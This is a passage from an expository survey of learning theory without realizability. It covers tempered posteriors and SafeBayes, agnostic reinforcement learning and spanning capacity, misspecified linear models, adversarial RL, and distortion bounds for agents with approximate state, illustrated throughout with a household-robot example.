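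The result is consistent with the mixture bound, which holds for false hypotheses too, although the two seem to conflict. The mixture did better than the bound requires. In one run, after about 90 data points, its total log loss was lower than the best single model's by more than 30. If the data had come from the model and prior, the probability of such a large gap would have been below e^-30, or about 10^-13.

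The mixture gained this lead at the easy points, where all the inputs are zero. A model with many uncertain coefficients makes wide forecasts when the inputs are large, but its forecasts are narrow at zero because the coefficients have no effect there. By averaging over many such models, the learner imitated noise that is smaller at zero, which no single model in the class can do. The narrow forecasts reduced log loss at the easy points by more than the wrong coefficients increased it elsewhere, so Bayes' rule kept giving weight to the wrong coefficients. Shalizi also discusses the advantages of predicting with a combination of models known to be wrong. Those advantages are real for log loss, but here they came with higher squared error.

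This cannot happen if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. For the two coins, adding all the biases between 0.2 and 0.8 is enough. For the regression models, the designer would have to allow every mixture of bell curves as the noise, which is impractical.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to learn whether similar failures occur in real data. But the failure persisted under most of the other priors they tried, and in a milder form when the easy points were only close to zero. Other standard methods of choosing a model, including several kinds of cross-validation, also had severe problems with the same data.

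### Tempered posteriors

One remedy is to make the learner respond less strongly to data. A tempered posterior raises each hypothesis's likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior weight:

posterior weight of f ∝ w(f) · f(x₁…xₙ)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner's beliefs never change. For the two coin hypotheses, η = 0.1 reduces the log odds after 100 tosses from 40 bits to 4, so the robot favours 0.8 by 16 to 1 instead of 10^12 to 1.

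The right value of η depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. The obvious Bayesian method is to pick the η whose mixture forecasts have the lowest total log loss. This fails in the regression problem because the bad mixture has low log loss. The SafeBayes algorithm, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, instead calculates the log loss of each hypothesis's own forecast at each data point, then averages these losses, weighted by the tempered posterior. Bad models can then no longer get a low loss by having their forecasts averaged. The algorithm adds up the average losses for each candidate η and picks the η with the lowest total.

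Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25 values of η between 1 and 1/256 in their main experiments. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes. When the model was wrong, SafeBayes did far better and soon settled on the right number of inputs. It needed about twice as much data as when the model was correct, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. SafeBayes is proven to find the nearest distribution if it averages the posteriors from all sample sizes so far and there is a limit on how much the hypotheses' probabilities can differ. The regression models break that limit, so the evidence that SafeBayes works for them is experimental.

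Tempering therefore helps when a good hypothesis is available but the posterior spreads its weight over bad ones. If log loss is all that matters, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend standard Bayes. Tempering also does not help when the hypothesis nearest the truth leads to bad decisions. In the plates example, a learning rate of η = 0.1 makes the odds in favour of hypothesis A after 1,000 mornings about 100 to 1 instead of 10^20 to 1, but the robot still makes a single trip. It would make two trips only if hypothesis B had at least 47% of the weight, so a lower learning rate would help only if it kept the robot almost as uncertain as it was at the start.

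A more general form of the tempered posterior replaces log loss with whatever loss the user cares about. Grünwald and van Ommen trace this form back at least to work by Vovk in 1990. The robot could score each hypothesis by the reward that its advice would have earned. After 1,000 mornings, A's advice would have earned about 1,000 units less reward than B's, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the odds would be about 22,000 to 1 in favour of B. This is the exponential weights method, and its guarantee is agnostic. But it works here only because the robot sees the floor every morning, even when it makes two trips.

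## What reinforcement learning can guarantee without realizability

Exponential weights could find the better advice about the breakfast plates because the robot saw the floor whichever way it carried them. More often, an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Agnostic reinforcement learning is the study of what guarantees such an agent can have when its class may contain no true model or optimal policy. The learner starts with a class of policies and, in any MDP, has to find one whose expected reward is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ.

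Sorting objects into rubbish and belongings is the special case of reinforcement learning with a horizon of one step. There are only two labels, so the robot can infer the reward for one from the reward for the other and use every example to score every rule in its class. Li points out that a longer horizon adds two difficulties. The robot has to explore deliberately to get the data it needs, and its errors at one step affect all the later ones. A classifier that labels 95% of objects correctly gets 95% of the reward, but a robot with a 95% chance of getting each turn of a 20-turn combination lock right opens the lock only 36% of the time.

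### One sequence that pays

The lock also shows how many attempts exploration can take. With A possible actions at each of H steps, one of the A^H sequences earns the reward, and each failed attempt rules out only one sequence. A learner that never repeats a sequence therefore needs (A^H + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about 524,000 for 20 turns to the left or right.

Random rewards make the search longer. If the correct sequence is rewarded with probability 0.6 and every other sequence with probability 0.5, the robot needs on the order of 100 attempts at each sequence to detect the difference, or about 100 million episodes in total. By comparison, 3,510 labelled examples are enough to choose among the same number of classification rules, about a million. With 95% probability, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on those examples has an error rate within 0.1 of the best rule's.

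Li gives the general result. For some class of N policies in an environment with S states, every learner needs at least on the order of

min(A^H, N, SA)/ε²

samples, whereas a classifier needs about ln N/ε². Each term in the minimum corresponds to a known method. The learner can run every policy in turn, which takes about N/ε² episodes, or fill in a table for every state and action. It can also act completely at random and score each policy on the episodes in which the random actions happened to match that policy's choices. Every episode then provides data about many policies, but a given policy matches only one episode in A^H. This is practical for three steps with two actions, where one episode in eight matches, but not for 20 steps.

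An agnostic learner may do poorly because its policy class contains no good policy. It may also be unable to find an optimal policy that is in the class, such as the optimal sequence in the class of all sequences.

### Spanning capacity

Many policy classes are much easier to learn than the class of all sequences. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) introduced a measure of this difficulty called spanning capacity. It is defined by counting the state-action pairs that at least one policy in the class reaches at a given step of a deterministic MDP. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all deterministic MDPs and steps. It depends only on the policy class, as VC dimension depends only on the class of rules. If the count is large, a reward could be at any one of that many pairs, and each episode checks only one of them.

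Suppose every policy in a class has the robot follow a fixed routine except in one situation, where it calls for help. With 1,000 possible situations at each of 20 steps, the class has 20,000 policies, one for each situation. In a deterministic world, the routine leads along a single path. Each policy leaves that path at most once and then follows the routine again, so the policies reach at most 21 situation-action pairs at the last step, and the spanning capacity is 21.

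The rules that throw away every object below some cut-off weight have a VC dimension of only 1, but their spanning capacity can be enormous. In one MDP, the first object weighs 500 g. If the robot keeps it, the next one weighs 250 g, and if the robot throws it away, the next one weighs 750 g. Each later object's weight is the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still lie, so the robot's choices are a binary search for its own cut-off. After 20 objects there are 2^20 possible sequences of choices, each produced by some cut-off. If only one sequence earns a reward, finding it is as hard as opening the lock. An agnostic guarantee has to hold in every MDP, including this one, even though no household produces rubbish in this way.

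| Policies, with two actions | Spanning capacity |
|---|---|
| A single decision (H = 1) | at most 2 |
| A routine with one exception | H + 1 |
| A routine with up to ℓ exceptions | of order H^ℓ |
| Cut-off rules, with enough cut-offs | 2^H |
| Every possible policy | at most 2^H or 2S, whichever is smaller |

Li proves that spanning capacity largely determines how much data a learner needs when it has a simulator that can start from any state. If C is the spanning capacity, every learner needs at least on the order of C/ε² samples in the worst case, and on the order of H · C · ln(N/δ)/ε² samples are enough. The algorithm that achieves the second bound repeatedly samples a small random world, simulating only the states and actions that some policy in the class would reach there. It then averages each policy's reward across the sampled worlds.

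For the class with one exception, if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, simulating about 2,700 sampled worlds for at most 230 steps each is enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best with 95% probability. That takes about 625,000 steps in total, while testing the 20,000 policies separately to the same accuracy would take 1.1 billion.

### Learning without a simulator

A robot in a real home cannot put everything back as it was and try a different action. This hardly matters in a deterministic world, because the robot can return to a state by repeating the actions that led there. In a random world, it may never see the same state again, so a small spanning capacity is not enough to guarantee efficient learning.

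Li proves this with an environment that gives the robot one of 2^(2H) combination locks at random in each episode, or one of about a trillion when H = 20. A small fraction of the locks reward the optimal policy more than others, and the observations don't reveal which locks these are or whether the robot has made a wrong turn. The robot almost never meets the same lock twice, so it cannot try a second sequence on it. For any whole number ℓ of at least 2, Li finds a class whose spanning capacity is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2) but which needs on the order of 1/ε^ℓ episodes, up to a limit of 2^(H/3). No fixed polynomial in the spanning capacity, H and 1/ε can therefore bound the number of episodes needed for all these classes. Online learning is feasible for classes that have small spanning capacity and also meet a structural condition Li calls the sunflower property. All the classes with small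 spanning capacity in the table meet this condition.

Value functions can make learning feasible where policies cannot. Another of Li's locks has only two underlying states at each step, on track and off track. The robot sees an image instead of the state, and it doesn't know which state each image belongs to. For H = 20, about a million images at each step belong to the on-track state and about a trillion to the off-track state. The policy class contains all 2^H sequences of turns, including the optimal one. Even with a simulator, any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from this class needs a number of samples exponential in H. An image chosen at random is on track only about once in a million times, and the robot hardly ever sees the same image twice.

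Suppose the robot instead starts with a class of value functions that contains Q*. Li cites a 2024 algorithm that then needs an amount of data polynomial in H, the logarithm of the class's size, and a measure of how widely policies can spread over the states. That measure is only 2 for this lock. Q* is positive only for on-track images, so a small class leaves few possible ways to sort the images. The lower bound still holds because a learner without such a class has to allow for every way of sorting them. The number of value functions is then doubly exponential in H, so its logarithm is exponential in H.

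Realizability matters even when an expert helps. Suppose the robot can ask an expert for the value, under the expert's own policy, of any action in any state it encounters. If the expert's policy is in the robot's class, the number of episodes the robot needs is polynomial in A, H and the logarithm of the size of the class. Li proves that if the expert's policy is not in the class, the robot may need a number of episodes at least proportional to the spanning capacity, which is about a million for cut-off rules over 20 steps.

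### How small errors add up

Agnostic guarantees hold however wrong the class is. A less ambitious approach is to assume that the class contains something nearly right and accept some regret for the remaining error.

Suppose the robot's model has exact rewards but slightly wrong transition probabilities. For any state and action, its probability for any set of next states is off by at most ε. One can then pair runs of the model with runs in the real home so that they diverge with probability at most ε at each step, and at most Hε over an episode of H steps. If the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most Hε. The estimate may be too high for the policy that looks best in the model and too low for the policy that is actually best. A robot that follows the model's best policy therefore loses at most 2Hε per episode compared with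 the actual best policy, or 2HεT over T episodes.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.02 per episode. Suppose the robot also has to learn which model in its class to use, and this adds regret of at most 10√T over T episodes. After 10,000 episodes, learning accounts for up to 1,000 units of regret and the model's error for up to 200. The two bounds are equal at 250,000 episodes. After a million, learning accounts for up to 10,000 and the error for up to 20,000, and more experience will not bring the guaranteed average loss below 0.02.

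The regret of any policy is at most T, so a linear term is informative only if its slope is below 1. A robot that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps in a one-day episode, so the 2HεT bound is useless unless the model's error is below about six in a million at every step.

Much of the research on this problem assumes that transition probabilities and rewards are nearly linear in known features, which are numbers that describe each state and action. *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes a regret term proportional to εT as unavoidable in this setting. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) gives a family of nearly linear problems where every algorithm's regret grows linearly on at least one problem.

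### Nearly linear values

The 2HεT calculation assumes that the robot already has the nearly correct model, but finding one can be much harder. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), by Du and colleagues, considers an agent with d features for each state and action. Weighted sums of these features approximate the values of every policy to within an error of order √(H/d). The agent may still need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon H to find a near-optimal policy. The same is true if weighted sums approximate the transition probabilities and rewards that closely. For H = 20 and d = 200,000, √(H/d) is 0.01, so a small error seems enough to make learning infeasible.

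Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, explain this with a one-step, noiseless problem. The learner chooses among k actions, each described by d features, and the reward of every action is within ε of a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights for all actions. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. If d is at least 8 ln(k)/ε², the k actions can have feature vectors of length 1 such that the inner product of any two is at most ε in absolute value.

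Suppose action 7 gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. If the weights equal the feature vector of action 7, the weighted sum is 1 for action 7 and within ε of 0 for every other action. The weights can be chosen the same way for any other action, so every problem with a single rewarded action is nearly linear. For a million actions and ε = 0.1, about 11,000 features are enough. These features can approximate every action's reward to within 0.1, yet the learner still has to try about 500,000 actions on average to find the rewarded one.

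The learner can try far fewer actions if it accepts a larger error. Lattimore and colleagues prove that it can choose about 4d ln ln d + 16 actions in advance, observe their rewards and fit the weights by least squares. The action with the highest predicted reward is then within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With d = 1,000 features and ε = 0.001, about 7,700 actions are enough to get within about 0.091 of the best, even if there are billions to choose from. But to get within 0.002, the learner has to try more than 10^13 actions for some sets of features.

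The two results are therefore compatible. The positive result allows fast learning, but it multiplies the approximation error by about √d. In the hard cases of Du and colleagues, the error is of order √(H/d), and multiplying it by √d gives √H. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, this is more than an agent could lose, so the positive result gives no useful guarantee in those cases.

Lattimore and colleagues also explain why ordinary regression avoids this problem. Its average squared error after n examples is of order d/n + ε², so d does not multiply ε². A regression learner is tested on inputs from the same distribution as its examples, so an error on a rare input hardly affects the average. An agent, however, looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, and the prediction may be wrong for that very action.

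When rewards are noisy and the learner has n rounds, their regret bound is of order √(dn ln(nk)) + εn√d ln n. Up to constants and logarithms, the second term, which is linear in n, exceeds the first after 1/ε² rounds, regardless of the number of features. They show that the bound is nearly tight when the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds. When there are far fewer actions than rounds, the learner can avoid the linear term by ignoring the features and recording the average reward of each action.

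The error also grows as the agent looks further ahead. With a simulator and d features that approximate the values of all policies to within ε, Lattimore and colleagues obtain a policy whose loss is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor per step. If γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most 100. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of that total with 100 features requires the features to approximate values to within 0.00001.

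Computation can be a barrier even without approximation error. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, assume that the values of every policy in a chosen class are exactly linear in d known features. Policies outside the class may include the optimal one, and their values need not be linear. The learner must find a policy nearly as good as the best in the class.

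Karimi and Tan prove that getting within 0.05 of the best policy in the class is NP-hard if each policy takes the action with the highest weighted sum of a second set of features. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the horizon and the numbers of features. If the policies choose at random but favour actions with higher sums, the time has to grow almost exponentially in the cube root of d, assuming a stronger conjecture about computation. Both results hold even if the learner has a simulator. Efficient algorithms exist for such learners if the values of all policies are linear, but Karimi and Tan don't assume linearity for policies outside the class, which the learner doesn't intend to use.

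### Whether a model has to be accurate everywhere

Appel and Kosoy criticise bounds with a linear term for two reasons. Most of these bounds apply only to learners without a model of the environment, and they typically require the approximation to be uniformly accurate over the state space. Appel and Kosoy object that realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. For example, a robot's simulator may be excellent on dry tiles but badly wrong on ice.

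Much of the literature fits this description. The bounds of Lattimore and colleagues depend on the largest error over all actions. In *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025) study learners that control a physical system without resetting it. Their main results assume that the true dynamics are in the class. They say this assumption is easy to relax if a single candidate is closest to the truth across all states and actions. That condition fails if one simulator is best in the kitchen and another is best on the icy doorstep.

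But uniform accuracy is not always necessary. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) proves regret bounds for learners that use value functions or models. Regret over T episodes is of order √T + ζT, multiplied by a polynomial in the horizon H and the complexity of the class. ζ bounds the average error over the states and actions that a policy encounters, so the error can reach its maximum in some states. The algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the data within a tolerance that allows for misspecification, and follows the most optimistic one. The paper also gives a version that does not require ζ in advance.

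Suppose the simulator is exact except on the doorstep, where it is completely wrong. The largest error is then 1, so a uniform bound is useless. But if no policy puts the robot on the doorstep for more than one step in 10,000, the average error is at most 0.0001. This at least partly answers both of Appel and Kosoy's criticisms. But among the papers on learning models that Li and Yang survey, only two allow for misspecification, and both require uniform accuracy, so Appel and Kosoy are right about what is typical.

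The local condition does not allow every gap in a model, though. Li and Yang describe the states that matter as those a policy can reach with a high enough probability. The robot could go to the doorstep and stay there all day, and a policy that does so has an average error close to 1. Their result therefore helps with regions that are hard to reach, but not with regions the robot could easily enter and ought to avoid. An optimistic learner has a particular reason to enter regions it ought to avoid if its hypotheses overestimate the reward there.

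Even a large error in a place the robot visits constantly may not hurt its performance. A standard algorithm for linear problems can have regret of ρT when its class has a uniform error of ρ. But *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) gives examples in which regret grows more slowly than T even though the error exceeds the difference in reward between the best action and the others.

For example, suppose the robot can load the dishwasher in two ways, with average rewards of 0.9 for method A and 0.8 for method B. In every hypothesis in its class, A's reward is exactly twice B's. The best hypothesis, 1.13 for A and 0.57 for B, is off by 0.23 for both methods, more than twice the difference between their true rewards. But whatever mixture of data the robot collects, it estimates a positive reward for B and twice that for A, so it always chooses A and has no regret. If the true rewards were swapped,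 the robot would still always choose A and would lose 0.1 each time.

Whether a misspecified class leads to bad decisions thus depends on where its errors fall, and a bound based only on their size must cover the worst case. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) reports simulations in which two algorithms performed reasonably well even though a linear model was wrong about up to 40% of the probability of some transitions. The simulations used a single artificial environment with randomly chosen errors, so they are weak evidence about a home, where the errors are likely to have a pattern.

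### Environments that change between episodes

Another way to weaken the realizability assumption is to let the environment change between episodes. In adversarial reinforcement learning, an opponent who may want the learner to fail can choose new transition probabilities or rewards for each episode. The learner is usually compared with the best policy in hindsight, the single policy that would have earned the most total reward over the same episodes. In prediction, the exponential weights algorithm achieves low regret against this kind of benchmark on any sequence of outcomes.

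Appel and Kosoy describe adversarial reinforcement learning as "plagued by statistical intractability results". They cite a theorem that gives a family of environments in which regret against the best policy in hindsight is exponential in the horizon.

Another version of the 20-turn lock shows how this can happen with very few states. After each turn, a lamp on the lock lights up red or green. One colour means all the turns so far were correct, and the other means at least one was wrong. If the meaning of the colours never changes, there are only two states at each step after the first, so the robot has at most 78 pairs of state and action to try. It can try at least one new pair in every episode until it finds the code.

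Now suppose someone secretly picks at random, for each turn of each new episode, which colour means "correct". The code stays the same, and within each episode the lock is still an ordinary MDP with two states per step. But the robot can no longer learn anything from the colours, so it has to try whole sequences again. It can expect about 524,000 failures before its first success. The best policy in hindsight ignores the lamp, enters the code every time and never fails, so the robot's expected regret is also about 524,000, and it doubles with each turn added to the code.

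The robot could treat each of the 2^20 sequences as a separate lever and use an algorithm for adversarial bandits, problems where an opponent sets the reward of every lever in each round. The standard guarantee is a regret of order √(NT) for N levers over T episodes, which is uninformative until T reaches about a million.

Appel and Kosoy object that even where adversarial learning is feasible, the environment must have a simple and unambiguous description within each trial. In adversarial linear bandits, for example, the opponent can change the reward function every round, but it must always be a linear function of the action. A guarantee of this kind can still hold when a household changes its habits overnight, but only if the learner's class contains an exact description of each day.

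Hindsight regret is also a strange benchmark for a robot that lives with people. It compares the robot's reward with what the best policy would have earned if everyone had behaved as they did, although people might have reacted differently to a robot that followed that policy. Appel and Kosoy instead use maximin regret, which compares the robot's reward with the most it could have guaranteed in the worst case.

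## Guarantees for agents that keep only an approximate state

A household robot might do its chores well with a summary of the home that records only which room it is in, what it is holding and whether the sink is full. The summary would not be a Markov state, and no model built on it would be exactly true. One reply to the argument against realizability is that this doesn't matter, because an agent needs only a useful summary. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2022) proves a version of this reply. Its theorem covers every environment with finitely many actions and observations, and the bound does not depend on the number of environment states.

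### The agent and what it stores

Their agent runs continuously, with no episodes and no resets of the home, and it doesn't know how long it will operate. It cannot keep its whole history, so at each step it computes a new agent state from the old one, its last action, the new observation and sometimes a random number.

The agent state has three parts. The situational state describes current circumstances, such as "in the kitchen, holding a plate". The epistemic state holds what the agent has learned, and the algorithmic state holds things like a clock. The designer chooses a finite set of situational states, a fixed rule for updating them, and a rule that gives each step a reward between 0 and 1.

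The agent learns by a version of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated future rewards. The table has one entry for each situational state and action. Rewards k steps ahead count for γ^k as much as immediate ones, where γ = 1 − 1/τ, so τ is roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead. Every entry starts at τ, the largest possible discounted total. In the simpler of the two algorithms in the paper's 2021 preprint, τ is fixed and each step goes as follows:

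1. The agent takes the action with the highest entry for its current situational state, breaking ties at random.
2. It observes the result, works out its new situational state, and adds one to N, the number of times it has tried that action in the old state.
3. It computes a target, which is the reward, plus γ times the highest entry for the new state, plus a bonus proportional to 1/√N.
4. It moves the old entry a fraction (1 + 2τ)/(N + 2τ) of the way to the target, and never lets the entry exceed τ.

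The bonus makes rarely tried actions look attractive so that the agent explores them, and the bonus shrinks as experience accumulates. In the main algorithm, the planning horizon τ grows as the fifth root of the number of steps so far. At one step a second, the agent would plan about 30 seconds ahead after a year, and it would need more than 10^17 years before it planned a day ahead. The agent also resets its counts at steps 20, 40, 80 and so on, which makes it overwrite what it learned earlier. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou included the resets to simplify the analysis and call them impractical.

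### Distortion

Many histories lead to the same situational state, and the best achievable future may differ among them. The distortion is the most that the optimal value of any one action can differ between two histories that lead to the same situational state. Because the agent's planning horizon grows, the theorem uses the largest distortion over all planning horizons beyond a certain length.

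Suppose that each morning the robot takes out the rubbish by the back door or the front door, and that the back path is muddy on half of all mornings, at random. The rewards are:

| | Path clear | Path muddy |
|---|---|---|
| Back door | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Front door | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The camera shows the path, but the designer's update rule ignores it, so the robot merges the two situations into one. Tomorrow's mud doesn't depend on today's, so the value of using the back door differs between the merged situations only because today's reward differs. The distortion is 0.04. The best policy that depends on the path earns (0.62 + 0.59)/2 = 0.605 a morning, while the best policy that ignores it always uses the back door and earns 0.60. Merging the two situations therefore lowers the robot's reward by 0.005 a morning.

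Dong, Van Roy and Zhou prove that their agent's average reward is eventually at most four times the distortion below the best that any policy could earn, even one with unlimited memory. For the robot, the best is 0.605 and four times the distortion is 0.16, so the guarantee is an average reward of at least 0.445. A robot that used the front door every morning would also meet this guarantee.

Some loss is unavoidable, as an example from Dong, Van Roy and Zhou shows when applied to a robot that cleans either the kitchen or the hall each day. The robot receives a reward of 1 if today's room differs from yesterday's and 0 otherwise, so alternating earns 1 a day. If its situational state never records which room it cleaned last, the distortion is 1. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou conclude that the loss can equal the distortion, because they consider only two policies that ignore the past, always cleaning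 the kitchen and always cleaning the hall, and both earn nothing. But a robot that picks a room by tossing a coin also ignores the past, and it earns 0.5 a day on average, so the unavoidable loss here is half the distortion. If the designer adds one bit to record the last room, the distortion falls to zero and the theorem guarantees that the robot will learn to alternate.

A loss of four times the distortion is good by the standards of earlier methods. Some older planning methods can lose about the distortion multiplied by a policy's averaging time, even when they know exactly how the environment works. The averaging time, which is also important in the new theorem, is the smallest number τ such that the policy's expected average reward over any T steps, after any history, is within τ/T of its long-run average. With an averaging time of 100 and a distortion of 0.005, these older methods can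 lose about 0.5 per step, compared with 0.02 under the new theorem.

The theorem's guarantee depends on the averaging time of the best policy based on the situational state. If that time is infinite, there is no guarantee, because the agent may be unable to undo an early mistake. For example, a robot that lets the front door lock behind it on its first day might never get back inside.

### Large distortion with little loss

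Distortion can also be very large when the summary is nearly perfect. Suppose the mud lasts for weeks, so that each morning the path is as it was the day before with probability 0.99. Ignoring the path still loses the robot only 0.005. To a robot that always picks the better door, a clear path is worth 0.03 more each morning than a muddy one. This advantage shrinks by 2% a morning as the path's present state becomes a poorer guide to the future, so it totals 1.5. The distortion for a robot that plans far ahead is now 1.51, and four times that is more than 6, although no policy can earn more than 1 a morning.

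A test case in the same paper has this problem. An agent runs a service station with room for one customer, who pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 and always takes one step. Slow service is free and finishes with probability 1/2 at each step. If the last 12 customers were each served in one step, a new customer is certain to arrive at a vacant station. Otherwise, the probability is about 0.1 per step. The situational state records only whether a customer is present, so it does not distinguish a station with a good reputation from one with a bad reputation.

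Serving everyone fast earns $0.50 a step, while serving everyone slowly earns about $0.09. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou compare their Q-learning agent with two simpler agents that start with slow service and never abandon it. One assumes that customers will keep arriving at the present rate, which makes fast service look unprofitable. The other tries a little fast service and finds almost no benefit, because one slow service in 12 is enough to ruin the station's reputation. Averaged over 200 simulated runs, the Q-learning agent eventually did better than both. It used smoother schedules in these runs than the ones in the theorem.

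The theorem cannot explain this success. A station with a bad reputation has to serve 12 customers quickly to recover, which takes about 120 steps. It earns $6 in that time, compared with $60 for a station with a good reputation. The distortion is therefore about $54, and the theorem allows a loss of four times that on every step.

The theorem's timescale is no more realistic. For two situational states and two actions, the preprint's bound on average regret stays above 1, the largest possible value, for at least the first 4 × 10^16 steps. At one step a second, that is 1.3 billion years. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou say that bounds of this kind "tend to be very weak" and rarely predict actual performance, and they offer theirs as a source of qualitative insight.

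### When nobody can measure the distortion

Zero distortion means that the optimal value of each action depends on the history only through the situational state. This is value realizability for the class of tables the agent can store. Distortion measures how badly this assumption fails, and the failure adds a linear term to the theorem's regret bound. Appel and Kosoy's objection to uniform accuracy applies here too, because distortion is a maximum over every possible history, including those the robot will never experience.

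To calculate the distortion, the designer would need to know the optimal value of every action after every history, which would make learning unnecessary. Without these values, the theorem is still true, but nobody can calculate the performance it guarantees. A robot that gets a reward of 0.6 per step may have found the best policy, or there may be another policy that would get 0.9.

If the robot kept a log, its designers could detect some distortion by checking whether the same action in the same situational state earned more after some histories than after others. But they couldn't conclude from any log that the distortion is small. Suppose a cupboard has a 20-turn combination lock, and the robot's situational state doesn't record its last 19 turns. Until the robot happens to enter the code, nothing in its data distinguishes the history in which one more turn would open the cupboard from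 the million others.

The designer also has to choose the update rule before the robot learns anything, which Dong, Van Roy and Zhou list as a limitation. Their theorem does not cover agents that adjust their update rule as they learn. They give the example of MuZero, a program that reached superhuman play in chess, Go, shogi and arcade games.

Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022) prove a guarantee for one special case in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*. Like Levine and colleagues, they consider environments with a small part that matters for control and a large part that doesn't. Their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy, and the amount of data it needs is polynomial in the size of the small part and almost independent of the size of the large one. But the guarantee itself assumes that the true environment divides in this way.

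### Approximate information states

We can also judge a summary by what it predicts about the next step. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes an information state as an exact Markov summary that the agent can update at each step. An approximate information state meets the same conditions with some error.

*Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) gives a version that uses sets of possible outcomes instead of probabilities. For each history and action, it compares the set of possible costs and next summaries given the full history with the set given only the summary. The summary has error ε if no member of either set is ever further than ε from the other set. For example, if the robot's full history implies that a trip upstairs will use 2% to 3% of its battery, and the summary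 allows for 2% to 3.4%, the error for that cost is 0.4 percentage points. A companion paper, *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023), proves a bound on how much performance an agent loses by planning with such a summary.

For the lasting mud, this approach gives a much better guarantee than distortion does. Suppose the robot ignores the path and uses a model in which the back door always earns 0.60 and the front door 0.59. The model's reward is off by at most 0.02 on any morning, so its estimate of any policy's average reward is also off by at most 0.02, even for a policy that depends on the path. The model's best policy therefore loses at most 0.04 a morning compared with the best policy overall. Distortion allowed a loss of more than 6 because it adds up the path's effects over all future mornings, most of which the robot cannot influence.

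In other problems, distortion is the less strict measure. Merging two situations that differ only in how dust settles behind a wardrobe causes no distortion, but the summary then fails as an information state if it has to predict the dust.

A one-step error is also easier to reduce by training, because the robot sees every day how well its summary predicted what came next. But the definition requires the error to be at most ε after every history, so the robot cannot confirm ε from its own experience, just as it could not confirm the distortion. The companion paper calls its learning example a toy problem and leaves open how to construct good summaries other than by dividing the states into cells.

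### A world bigger than the agent

If every summary the robot can store is wrong somewhere, the robot may do better to keep revising its summary to suit its present surroundings. Javed and Sutton (2024), in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that in many problems the agent is far smaller than the world, so it cannot represent the right action for every situation. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, conclude that a small agent must be good at choosing which information to take in, keep and discard.

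An agent with little memory can benefit from constantly revising its predictions even if the laws of its environment never change. Suppose the robot can store only one number, its probability that the kitchen door will be open a minute from now. The door is open half the time, and each minute it has a 0.99 probability of staying as it is. The best fixed value is 0.5, which gives a log loss of 0.69 per minute. If the robot instead sets the number to 0.99 whenever it sees that the door is open and to 0.01 whenever it sees that the door is shut, the loss falls to 0.056.

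The opposing view is that real problems usually have simple solutions, which a large enough agent can represent. On this view, an agent that keeps failing is too small or poorly trained, and one that has found the solution can stop learning. The door example is compatible with this view because "expect what you last saw" is a very short, fixed rule.

The right view probably depends on the chore. Loading a dishwasher may have a permanent solution, but hiding biscuits from a child who is learning the robot's habits does not. Larger computers would not clearly favour simple solutions, because the people and machines the robot deals with would have larger computers too.

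### The experiments of Lewandowski and colleagues

Lewandowski and colleagues, whose theorem places an automaton inside a universal environment, also propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, called interactivity. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex on its own but predictable given its past behaviour. The exact definition uses the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so the experiments use prediction error instead.

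The experiments have no external environment, so at each step the agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network turns this into the next action, and a separate linear predictor estimates a discounted sum of the actions to come. Before acting, the network plans the next ten actions. Two copies of the predictor are run on this plan, one frozen and one that learns from each action. Interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. The network adjusts its weights slightly to increase this difference, then acts, and the real predictor learns from the result. A high score requires actions that a predictor can predict well only if it keeps learning.

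Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of network, with up to four layers each. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, so a single layer could replace them all. A ReLU network sets negative values to zero between layers, which lets it represent far more functions. The linear networks sustained their interactivity, while the ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed. The linear networks' actions formed a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear rule could predict for a short time and one that kept updating could follow indefinitely. The ReLU networks' actions had no predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear networks helped a great deal, whereas widening them helped only marginally.

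The more expressive network did worse, which seems to count against the idea that a large enough agent will represent the solution. But the cause may be the training method. Lewandowski and colleagues note that planning ten actions through four layers amounts to training a network 40 layers deep, and that the resulting instability could partly explain the difference.

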